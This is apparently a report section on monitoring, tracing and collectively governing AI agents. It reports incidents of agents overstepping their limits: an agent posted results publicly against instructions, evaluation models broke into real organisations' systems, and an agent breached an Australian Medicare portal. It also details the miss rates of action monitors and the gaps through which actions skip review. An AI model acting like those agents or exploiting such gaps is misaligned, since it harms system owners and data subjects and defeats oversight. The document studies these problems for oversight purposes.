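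How quickly misconduct must be found depends on the harm. An airline may be able to change a wrongly booked ticket weeks later, but nobody can take back private data once strangers have copied it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless example from an internal test. An agent found a better way to train a small language model and published it on a public site, although OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it.

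### What the laboratories report about their own agents

The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. After several failures that it had not predicted from earlier tests, the company paused internal access to the model. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could allow a series of acceptable steps that led to a result nobody would have approved. A new monitor examines the whole session and can pause the agent and alert the user, who checks the record and decides whether to continue.

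OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. However, OpenAI gives no detection rates, and the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay. OpenAI also saw no serious evasion in the weeks after it restored access, though it presumably relied partly on the same monitor to detect evasion.

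*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind plans to control agents inside Google by treating each one as a possible rogue employee. A prototype monitor has reviewed a million completed coding tasks and passed suspicious ones to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread a request or been too eager to complete it. Google DeepMind tracks coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misconduct it catches) and the time it takes to respond.

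If recall counts only the monitored traffic, and misconduct is equally common in the rest, then

share of all misconduct caught = coverage × recall

A monitor that covers 60% of traffic and catches 80% of the misconduct there (its recall) catches 48% overall. Shah and Flynn give no values for coverage, recall or the false-positive rate, which largely determines how much work the reviewers have. Recall is hard to measure on real traffic because nobody knows how much misconduct the monitor missed, so companies have to test the monitor on known examples.

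### One monitor, five miss rates

Anthropic has published error rates for the monitor that replaced most permission requests in Claude Code. The monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, except for edits to files inside the user's project and commands that only read files. A quick classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer, and any action it flags goes to a slower classifier that reasons before deciding. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.

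Different tests of this monitor have produced very different results:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed | Share of harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real ones by agents at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% (of 10,000 real actions) |
| 1,000 invented data thefts | 5.7% | Not reported |
| 1,053 commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | Not reported |
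| 142 actions in a separate stress test | 81% | 20% |

The stress test comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user described the job, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. An AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's 17% is also uncertain, because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

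In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the monitor might treat this as permission to overwrite earlier versions of the work.

Checking actions in advance prevents some serious damage. At Anthropic, the monitor stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic also examined customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the sessions that used the monitor, compared with 6.3% of those in which people approved actions by hand. However, the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

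The monitor mostly judges an action by whether the agent's user wanted it. That suits a programmer who worries that an agent will delete her files, but it does little to stop a user who wants her agent to cheat someone. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of action even when the user requests them, such as sending secrets to outsiders, but a dishonest user can switch to a mode without the monitor. The rates in the table therefore don't measure how often a monitor would catch such a user.

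### How long real failures went unnoticed

In March 2026, some Meta employees could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, someone asked a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and an engineer followed the agent's flawed advice. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which first reported the incident, says the agent acted without approval. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the incident lasted about two hours. That probably includes both the time before anyone noticed and the time Meta took to fix the problem.

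A monitor that checked only the agent's actions might have missed this, because the agent gave what looked like an ordinary answer to a technical question and the engineer then took the step that exposed the data. To spot the danger beforehand, a reviewer would have needed to know what the proposed change would do and who was allowed to see the data.

Failures at Anthropic went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of Claude's hacking ability that should have run without internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the connection open, and three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

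The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. By then, at least 85 days had passed since the first. Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

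Anthropic had not been running its usual monitoring on these tests, and it accepts that watching the logs in real time would have helped. But the records were good enough to reveal six bad runs among 141,006 within about a day of searching, so the long delay was mainly because nobody had looked sooner.

One part of the episode ended sooner, when the security systems of PyPI, a public library of Python software, removed a malicious package about an hour after a model had published it. They could do this without knowing that an AI agent had made the package, which supports the case for putting defences where agents act. But 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package by then.

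### Storing, joining and reading the records

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically keep and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. Storing the records may cost less than processing them. In the earlier example, ten million agents each perform 100 actions a day. If each action adds 2,000 tokens of new text, or about 8 kilobytes, the agents produce 8 terabytes a day. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year of these records costs about $58,000 a month. If a cheap monitoring model costs 10 cents per million tokens, having it read each day's new text once costs $200,000 a day.

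Each request to the model repeats the earlier material. Over 100 steps of equal length, a log of complete requests would therefore take about 50 times as much space as a log of only the new text.

More storage doesn't help when different companies hold the records. Even within Claude Code, when the main agent hands a task to a helper agent, its instructions look like the user's to a monitor that has only the helper's session. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's original words are still available, and checks the helper's actions before the helper returns its result.

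Anthropic can do this because it supplies the monitor on both sides. In the Lisbon example, another company runs the hotel agent. If the travel assistant mistakenly asked for a room in March, the request would look normal to the hotel agent's monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. This would help one company's monitor read another's records, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

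Someone also has to review what the monitor flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that analysts face thousands of alerts a day. At Anthropic's false-flag rate of 0.4%, checking every false flag from the billion daily actions in the earlier example would take about 42,000 reviewers. Anthropic avoids most of this work by returning each refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user each time it pauses a session. Both methods work when the user wants to prevent the mistake, but somebody else has to review the flag if the user is the suspect.

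Reviewers may also need expertise in the subject. Suppose a bank's agent asks an applicant for extra proof of income. Srikumar and Nguyen note that a person with relevant expertise has to decide whether this was a defensible judgement or discrimination. Even an expert may be unable to tell from one case. If the agent asks 30% of one group for extra documents and 25% of another, an auditor needs about 1,250 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A small lender with 20 applicants a month would need more than ten years to reach that total of 2,500.

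Most published error rates come from programming, which is probably one of the easier fields to monitor. Reid and colleagues point out that software can check a program's output and that errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. They also report that researchers often disagree about how to measure even a single agent's failure rate.

### What companies miss when they examine less

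Since reading everything is expensive, companies have to choose what to examine. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets now determine this choice, and they want companies to base it on risk. Under this tiered approach, a bank would monitor an agent that checks loan applications for compliance much more closely than one that summarises meetings. But someone has to recognise the risk in advance. Meta's agent was analysing a question from an internal forum, so a tiered system might well have assigned it little monitoring.

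Claude Code sorts individual actions instead of whole agents. In the stress test that BestHub describes, 93 of the 253 actions skipped the classifiers. The published figures imply that these included 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that got through. Better classifiers would not have caught those 51, because the actions were never sent to them.

Rechecking flags with a second classifier lets more harm through, as in the earlier example with two monitors. Anthropic's quick classifier alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower classifier cut wrongful refusals to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the miss rate to 17%. If 100 of every million actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 wrongful refusals and let about ten more dangerous actions through. That may be a good trade if those ten actions delete files, but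 a bad one if they leak medical records.

Companies can also save effort by delaying some reviews. Shah and Flynn would allow this for low-risk actions that people can reverse, and would block particularly dangerous actions before they happen. But an action can look reversible when it isn't, as with OpenAI's public post.

Another option is to examine a random sample. Computer networks carry too much traffic to record in full, so tools such as NetFlow can log, for instance, one in every thousand packets, the small units in which data travels. An overseer who examines one agent action in a thousand at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 3,000 fraudulent messages, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing a single database deletion. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting spam and other repeated misconduct but very weak at detecting a single disastrous act. Randomly examining one in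 a thousand of Anthropic's test runs would have had only about a 0.6% chance of finding any of the six with break-ins. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to examine about 55,000 runs.

Sampling single actions also breaks up the sequences that OpenAI found it needed to see, so an overseer would do better to sample whole sessions.

Storing records costs less than reading them, so it may be best to keep complete records for several months and examine most of them only when there is a reason to. Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted, worked roughly like this. This approach can help identify victims and repair damage, but it usually comes too late to prevent the first harm. It also requires customers to let the company keep their records.

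### How little outsiders can check

Companies decide how much of this evidence to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* collected public information about 30 prominent agents through the end of 2025. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. The index covered eight safety topics for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from third-party testing for 23.

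The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of them replied with substantive comments. A company with an empty entry may have done testing and kept the results private. But a customer who wants to compare two agents' miss rates, or a regulator who wants to check them, would usually find no published results.

Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, says many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent they built on it. Nearly all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Two developers could therefore cite the same model's safety report even if one's agent had a reliable monitor and the other's had none.

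The index also excludes most small developers by design. An agent qualified only if it came from a company worth at least $1 billion or a developer prominent in AI safety initiatives, or if it attracted a lot of public interest. The freelance programmer's booking assistant would not have met any of these conditions.

### What a study of small developers would have to measure

The measurements and incidents in this section all come from large companies or their products. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have security staff and can switch off their own agents. A two-person company may have no security specialist and keep no logs. But its agents may have less access to sensitive systems, so we can't assume serious failures are more common there.

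A useful study would start with a random sample of services that people use. Since no complete register exists, researchers might draw the sample from the customer lists of payment companies and hosting firms, though this would miss agents that run at home. They would need to find out whether each developer keeps logs, for how long, and whether anyone reads them. About 385 services would be enough to estimate the proportion with logs, and the proportion whose logs are read, to within five percentage points.

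With the developers' consent, researchers could plant harmless imitations of misconduct, such as an unauthorised payment to a test account. They could measure how many the developers noticed and how long it took. They should also count false alarms.

Dishonest developers are unlikely to volunteer to be studied. Researchers could instead pose as customers, or they could compare two independent lists of misconduct. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many reappear in a second catch. Suppose victims report 60 cases, monitors find 40, and 12 cases are on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the victims' 60 cases, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all cases, there are 200 in total, of which 112 are on neither list. The true total would be higher if the most obvious cases tend to appear on both lists. The method also can't count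 kinds of harm that neither victims nor monitors notice.

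## Whether an act can be traced to a responsible person without exposing everyone

Someone who detects fraud by an AI agent still has to find out who is responsible, because lawsuits, certificates and registers all depend on it. But a system that can identify the owner of a dishonest agent can probably identify the owner of any agent, including one that a journalist uses to search public records or a patient uses to find a clinic.

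### From the action to the agent, and from the agent to its owner

Suppose a hotel wants to sue over 40 false refund claims sent by an AI agent. It has to connect the claims to a particular agent, and someone then has to connect that agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate links and argues that a court needs both. The hotel has nobody to sue if it has a perfect record of what the agent did but can't identify the principal, and a complete register of owners doesn't help if the hotel can't prove which agent sent the claims.

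They also argue that only tracing has legal force, because monitoring, reputations and access limits don't compensate anyone. That claim is a little too strong, since a bank can sometimes reverse a payment without learning who received it.

An action often can't be traced to an agent because the agent uses its owner's login, so the hotel can't tell which of them made the claims. The hotel may not care, because it can pursue the owner either way. But the distinction matters to the owner if the agent ignored her instructions, and to other people who use the same faulty agent service. Similarly, if a sub-agent signs its messages with its parent agent's key, the signature shows only that one of the agents sharing that key sent them.

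When credentials are stolen, both links can appear intact yet lead to an innocent person. Agents may make such theft easier. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Google observed a presumed attacker using a coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and start a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

An accurate record of an agent's owner can also fail to identify the person responsible. A fraudster might pay a student 100 euros to register agents in her name. The records would correctly identify her as the owner, and investigators would have to question her or follow the money to find the fraudster. He et al. expect a black market in verified owners, because earlier real-name systems have produced one.

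### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent got the portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

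OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after it searched billions of its own test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The agency had logs, which its staff later used to check OpenAI's account of the agent's actions. But it had not noticed the break-in, so it had no reason to ask who was responsible. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the agent. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might not have been discovered without the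 company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI could trace the action from its own records because it had built the agent, run it and given it the task. If a stranger had run the agent at home, Services Australia would probably have had only its own logs to work from. An agent identifier on each request would have given the agency someone to contact, but only once it had noticed something wrong.

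### A successful login in Spain

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a third party appears to have used an agent that ran on a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then searched on its own for further weaknesses in the application, which eventually let it open invoices and change personal data.

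Biometric Update presents this as an agent that "went rogue", but the AEPD describes an agent that someone used as a tool for an attack. The difference affects how likely investigators are to find the person responsible. OpenAI had not wanted its agent to break into the portal and eventually came forward, whereas a deliberate attacker has good reason to stay hidden.

The AEPD has not named the victim, the model or the attacker, or said whose login the agent used. Its account comes from the affected organisation's report, which the agency has not yet analysed. If the agent used an employee's password, the organisation's records would point to that employee.

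If the attacker used a commercial model, its provider may have a record of the whole session, linked to a customer's account and perhaps to payment details. But the provider might have mistaken the session for a security test. To identify the attacker, someone would have to match the times and commands in the victim's records with the provider's, and an authority would probably have to order the provider to name its customer. The attacker might also have opened the account with a stolen card.

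Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), warns in Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) that an agent with an overly powerful account, key or token can enter several services before anyone notices. Investigators would then need records from each service, and different organisations may hold them.

### China's split between two agencies

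Much of the identity industry wants every agent to be identifiable. In Biometric Update, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, says every action should trace back to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority. According to He et al., a national system in China tries to keep this link while hiding it from the businesses an agent deals with.

They are insiders. The lead author, Yifan He, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns a share of the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for two state bodies that run parts of the system and a third that manages company registration data. They disclose these interests and are unusually open about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check their description of it.

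Suppose a shop owner in Chengdu wants to register a purchasing agent:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, a government body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her face and identity. The ministry then sends the centre a reference number and confirms that she is a real person, but does not reveal her name. Any other service would get a different number for her.
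2. She installs a small program from the centre on her own computer. Her agent creates a private key, which never leaves the agent, and a matching public key. The centre stores the public key with her reference number and issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent.
3. When the agent orders from a supplier that requires accountability, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof. The supplier checks the proof and keeps a record of it without learning who she is.

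If the agent cheats the supplier, a legal authority can use that record to trace her. It orders the centre to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

| Party | What it holds | What it cannot learn from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Her name and reference number | Which agents she runs |
| State Information Center | Her reference number and the agents linked to it | Her name |
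| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) | The agent's public identifier and address | Who owns the agent |
| Supplier | Records of the agent's verified requests | Who owns the agent |

A thief who copied either agency's database would get only half of the link. The supplier never had her name, so it can't leak or sell it. But it also can't sue her without help from a legal authority, and few authorities would start a trace over a ten-dollar refund.

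Her privacy is limited even among businesses, because the agent has the same public identifier everywhere. Suppliers could pool their records to build a profile of the agent. If it also booked her family's appointments, the profile might reveal who she was.

The links in this system can still fail. Sub-agents that use the same connecting program share their parent's key. A paid stand-in who passes the face check once can then link any number of agents. Registration is voluntary, so a fraudster can leave his agent unlinked and use it wherever services don't require proof.

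### A record for each session, call or message

The system's designers also had to decide how often an agent should leave a record. Suppose the purchasing agent connects to an espresso machine dealer's website, searches the stock, buys a machine and later sends a message falsely reporting a cracked boiler.

With one record per session, the dealer could prove that the agent had connected to the site. With one per call, he would have a separate record of each request the agent made to the site, including the purchase. If the agent also signed every message, the dealer could prove that the report of the crack came from an agent with that signing key, and the agent's owner could not plausibly claim that the dealer had invented it.

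More detailed records make stronger evidence but reveal more about honest owners. If an agent makes 50 calls a day to one supplier, per-call recording gives that supplier 18,250 linked entries a year. He and colleagues chose to record each call, but only for services that require accountability. An agent can then also be cut off quickly, because a cancelled credential fails at the next call that requires proof. They leave open whether agents will also sign individual messages. That decision could matter more than the choice between recording sessions and recording calls in disputes about what an agent said, such as the false boiler report.

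### A planned launch and several similar projects

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was complete and due to open to the public in the third quarter of the year. Their paper therefore has no figures on how many people registered agents or how often authorities traced them. They promise to report these figures later where government rules allow, and say they will not treat an absence of traces as proof that the system deters misconduct.

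China has other agent-identity projects that are easy to confuse with the two-agency system. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents at a meeting in Beijing. A separate network began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a platform from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud, but lists neither the ministry nor the State Information Center as a partner. None of these announcements shows whether the two-agency system opened on schedule.

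### When one government controls both halves

He and colleagues admit that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat the separation, and they say Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. No technical barrier stops an improper request, so the protection depends on law and procedure.

Requiring two orders makes it harder for one official to look up an owner without leaving a trail, but it may do little to prevent mass tracing. If the law allowed bulk requests, an authority could trace a million agents with just two orders, one to the centre with the list of agents and one to the ministry with the reference numbers the centre returned.

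Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace. Combining them would give that body both halves of the link. The system also doesn't tell owners when an authority has identified them.

According to the paper, nobody should deploy such a system where courts can't credibly restrain the authority that traces people. The paper doesn't judge whether China meets this condition. It acknowledges that a critic could call the design "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". Based on the paper's own description of the design, that criticism seems largely right. The system could protect the shop owner well against a supplier that wanted to sell her data, but it would protect her much less from a government that wanted to know which agents she ran.

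### User-held credentials and cryptographic escrow

He and his colleagues compare their system with two alternatives. One is the EU's digital identity wallet, which lets people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. The team accepts that the wallet is the better choice for people who mainly fear the state.

The wallet serves people and businesses and has no built-in way to register their agents. Users decide what to disclose, so a dishonest owner could refuse to identify himself. A hotel could require a name before accepting a booking, but it would then hold personal data about every honest guest too.

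He and his colleagues also question how well the wallet protects privacy from the body that issues a credential. They say that, in the current formats, a credential carries the same signature from its issuer each time someone presents it. If a hotel passed that signature to the issuer, the issuer could recognise it and link the booking to the guest, even though EU law forbids issuers to track how people use their credentials without permission. The critics have an interest in a rival design, but the technical weakness they describe is specific enough for engineers to test and perhaps fix.

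The other alternative, cryptographic escrow, encrypts the link between an agent and its owner and divides the key among several holders. A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random number, say 7, and uses the line

f(x) = 42 + 7x

to give the holders 49, 56 and 63, the values at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two holders can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 42. One holder can't do this, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

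He and colleagues concede that cryptographic escrow resists abuse better than their design. Under escrow, an unlawful request that looks lawful fails unless enough holders cooperate. They say they used the two-agency split because the ministry's identity service already offered it, while cryptographic escrow would have required rebuilding the national service.

Cryptographic escrow has practical drawbacks too. If five holders are each independently available 95% of the time, a trace that needs all five will work only about 77% of the time. If any three are enough, it will work about 99.9% of the time, but anyone wanting to abuse the system has to pressure only three. The choice of holders matters as much as their number. A court, a privacy regulator and a civil liberties group would be harder to control together than five officials who answer to the same minister, who add little protection.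 However, He and colleagues expect that governments would appoint the holders in practice.

| Design | Who can identify the owner | Main protection against abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held credentials | Whoever the owner chooses to tell | The owner can refuse | A dishonest owner can also refuse |
| Two agencies | A legal authority that compels both | Two orders and two sets of records | One government may control both |
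| Cryptographic escrow | Any large enough group of key holders | The mathematics, unless enough holders cooperate | Holders may be unavailable or answer to the same government |

### Who may search the records

The Medicare case shows why investigators want access to providers' records. According to Information Age, in the week before the parliamentary hearing OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar break-ins on Australian government websites. Few victims could find such evidence themselves, and a two-person company could not afford a search on that scale.

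The same methods could be used for surveillance. A provider that can search its customers' sessions for attacks on government websites can also search them for people who asked about a strike or an abortion clinic, and a government might order it to. One safeguard would be to let investigators ask only about a particular victim and period, and have the provider return only matching sessions. An independent auditor would still have to check that the provider searched honestly and didn't use the request as an excuse to look further.

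Providers also have considerable power over what victims and the public learn. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia. The agency's security chief then planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident unless both agreed.

Compulsory reporting would reduce this power without giving the government access to everyone's records. Australia is considering such a rule for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI supports it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately. OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a more recent hack within 48 hours. But a reporting rule helps only when a company looks for incidents and is willing to admit them.

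### How long to keep the records

If OpenAI had deleted records of its agents' sessions after 30 days, the record of the Medicare session would have been gone by 18 July, before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack that led to its wider review. Services Australia needed to keep its own logs for at least 12 weeks to check OpenAI's account. OpenAI's review now goes back to November 2025, so it depends on records that are almost a year old.

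Those are OpenAI's own test and training runs, so keeping them for a year exposes few customers. Keeping customers' medical questions or legal documents for a year would be much more intrusive, and a thief or a court could obtain them. It may be better to delete the contents of ordinary sessions early and keep a short record of which agent contacted which service and when. That record would often be enough to identify an agent, but not to prove what it said. It could still reveal sensitive information, such as contact with a cancer clinic.

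In the Chinese system, suppliers keep these short records. He and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a large collection of data that authorities can demand. No single company holds all of it, but the permanent agent identifier makes it possible to combine what each one holds.

### From serious crimes to ordinary life

When Yifan He's company helped launch RealDID, an earlier Chinese identity scheme, he defended the government's role in identity checks by pointing out that people everywhere need government-issued identification to board a plane, according to SCMP's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*. But an airline checks a passenger's identity for one flight. An agent that proves it has a verified owner every time it contacts a shop, clinic or library could leave a record of much of the owner's daily life.

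He and his colleagues accept that tracing powers meant for serious crime could come to be used for minor offences and routine surveillance. They recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews, expiry dates for the powers and published statistics on their use. Registration could also become compulsory in practice, without any change in the law, if enough services refused agents without a credential. People whom the face check failed to recognise would then be shut out.

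At the formal request of authorised government agencies, the State Information Center can also block a person's reference number and cut off her agents without learning her name. For someone whose business depends on agents, being cut off could be as serious as losing a bank account. The proposal does not yet specify which agencies may request a block or how she could appeal.

Tracing across borders would require governments to trust one another's courts. If the Chengdu agent cheated a hotel in Lisbon, the hotel would need a Chinese authority's help to identify the agent's owner. He and colleagues argue that countries with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the request meets their own standards. They predict that trade between agents will split between these two groups of countries. Refusing a request could protect a dissident from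 a hostile government, but it could also protect a fraudster who had deliberately registered his agents in the refusing country.

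## Whether agents that each pass inspection can cause harm together

Tracing an act to its owner works when some agent did something wrong, but agents can also cause harm together when each one does what its owner wanted and would pass any inspection. Inspecting agents one at a time misses this kind of harm, which can come from feedback between agents, coordination that nobody agreed to, or a fault that many agents share.

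### Feedback in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a fund company had been using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This pushed up the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds.

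An inspector who tested the selling program on a quiet day would probably have found nothing wrong with it. But US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

AI agents could create similar loops in ordinary trade. Suppose a thousand cafés each tell a purchasing agent to order extra milk whenever the dairy's stock runs low. One large order could set off all the others and leave the dairy with nothing to sell, although each café's instruction was sensible.

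### High prices that nobody agreed on

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations of a market in which simple learning programs set prices. Each program could observe only the prices from the previous round. It tried different prices, recorded which ones earned most in each situation and gradually settled on those. With two sellers, profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This response made undercutting unprofitable. Nobody had programmed the sellers to cooperate, and they couldn't send each other messages.

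Someone who inspected either program would find software that sets prices to earn its owner the most money, which is legal. To see the harm, an inspector would have to compare both sellers' prices with their costs. A court might still struggle to act, because the law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement.

Having more sellers may help. The extra profit fell to 64% of the possible gain with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. But 200 sellers that all use the same pricing software may behave more like a few sellers.

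### One fault in a million agents

Suppose a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 100 a day. How far the number varies around 100 depends on whether the agents fail independently. If N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, then

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

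If failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. If ρ is 0.01, the last bracket is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

Even a correlation of only 0.01 between agents' failures means that once one agent has failed, each of the other 999,999 has about a 1% chance of having failed too, or 100 times the usual rate.

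The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 1,000 around an average of 100 means many quiet days and a few terrible ones. The simplest case is a fault in a shared model that some rare event sets off, such as an unusual date format. On 99 days out of 100, nothing happens. On the remaining day, the fault hits 1% of the agents, and about 10,000 fail at once. Using several models with unrelated faults would help:

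| Arrangement | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | More than 150 failures almost never |
| One shared model | 100 | 1,000 | About 10,000 failures, one day in 100 |
| Three models, shared equally | 100 | 580 | About 3,300 failures, three days in 100 |

An inspector who tested 300 agents on a random day would find no failures 99 times out of 100. Testing 3,000 agents that day would not improve the odds of finding one. The inspector would have to test under different conditions, and then a few agents on each model might be enough.

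### Too many pairs to test

Testing agents together is harder than testing them alone, because N agents form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million form about 500 billion. Testing each pair of a million agents for one second, one pair after another, would take nearly 16,000 years. Testing pairs could also miss harm that arises only when three or more agents interact.

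Most of these pairs never meet. If each agent deals with ten others a day, at most ten million pairs are active. Observing the interactions that take place is therefore much more practical than testing every possible one in advance, but the observer may see the harm only after it has begun.

### What agents did on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, researchers can observe whether agents with thousands of different owners pass on dangerous instructions or restrain one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a collection covering 14,490 agents. They searched for words such as "run", "should" and "how to" and found that 18.4% of posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. These posts drew a larger share of warnings, such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", than other posts did.

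Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents enforce norms. The evidence is thin, because a post advising others that they "should" read a poem would count as an instruction. Most replies were neutral, and agreement was more common than warnings. The data also don't show whether any agent carried out an instruction or heeded a warning.

The larger study by Zerhoudi and colleagues found little that resembled a working community. Most agents that wrote posts (91.4%) never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Just 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and leaked passwords and attack templates stayed on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook looks like a social network but does not function as one, which suggests that warnings between agents are a poor substitute for moderation.

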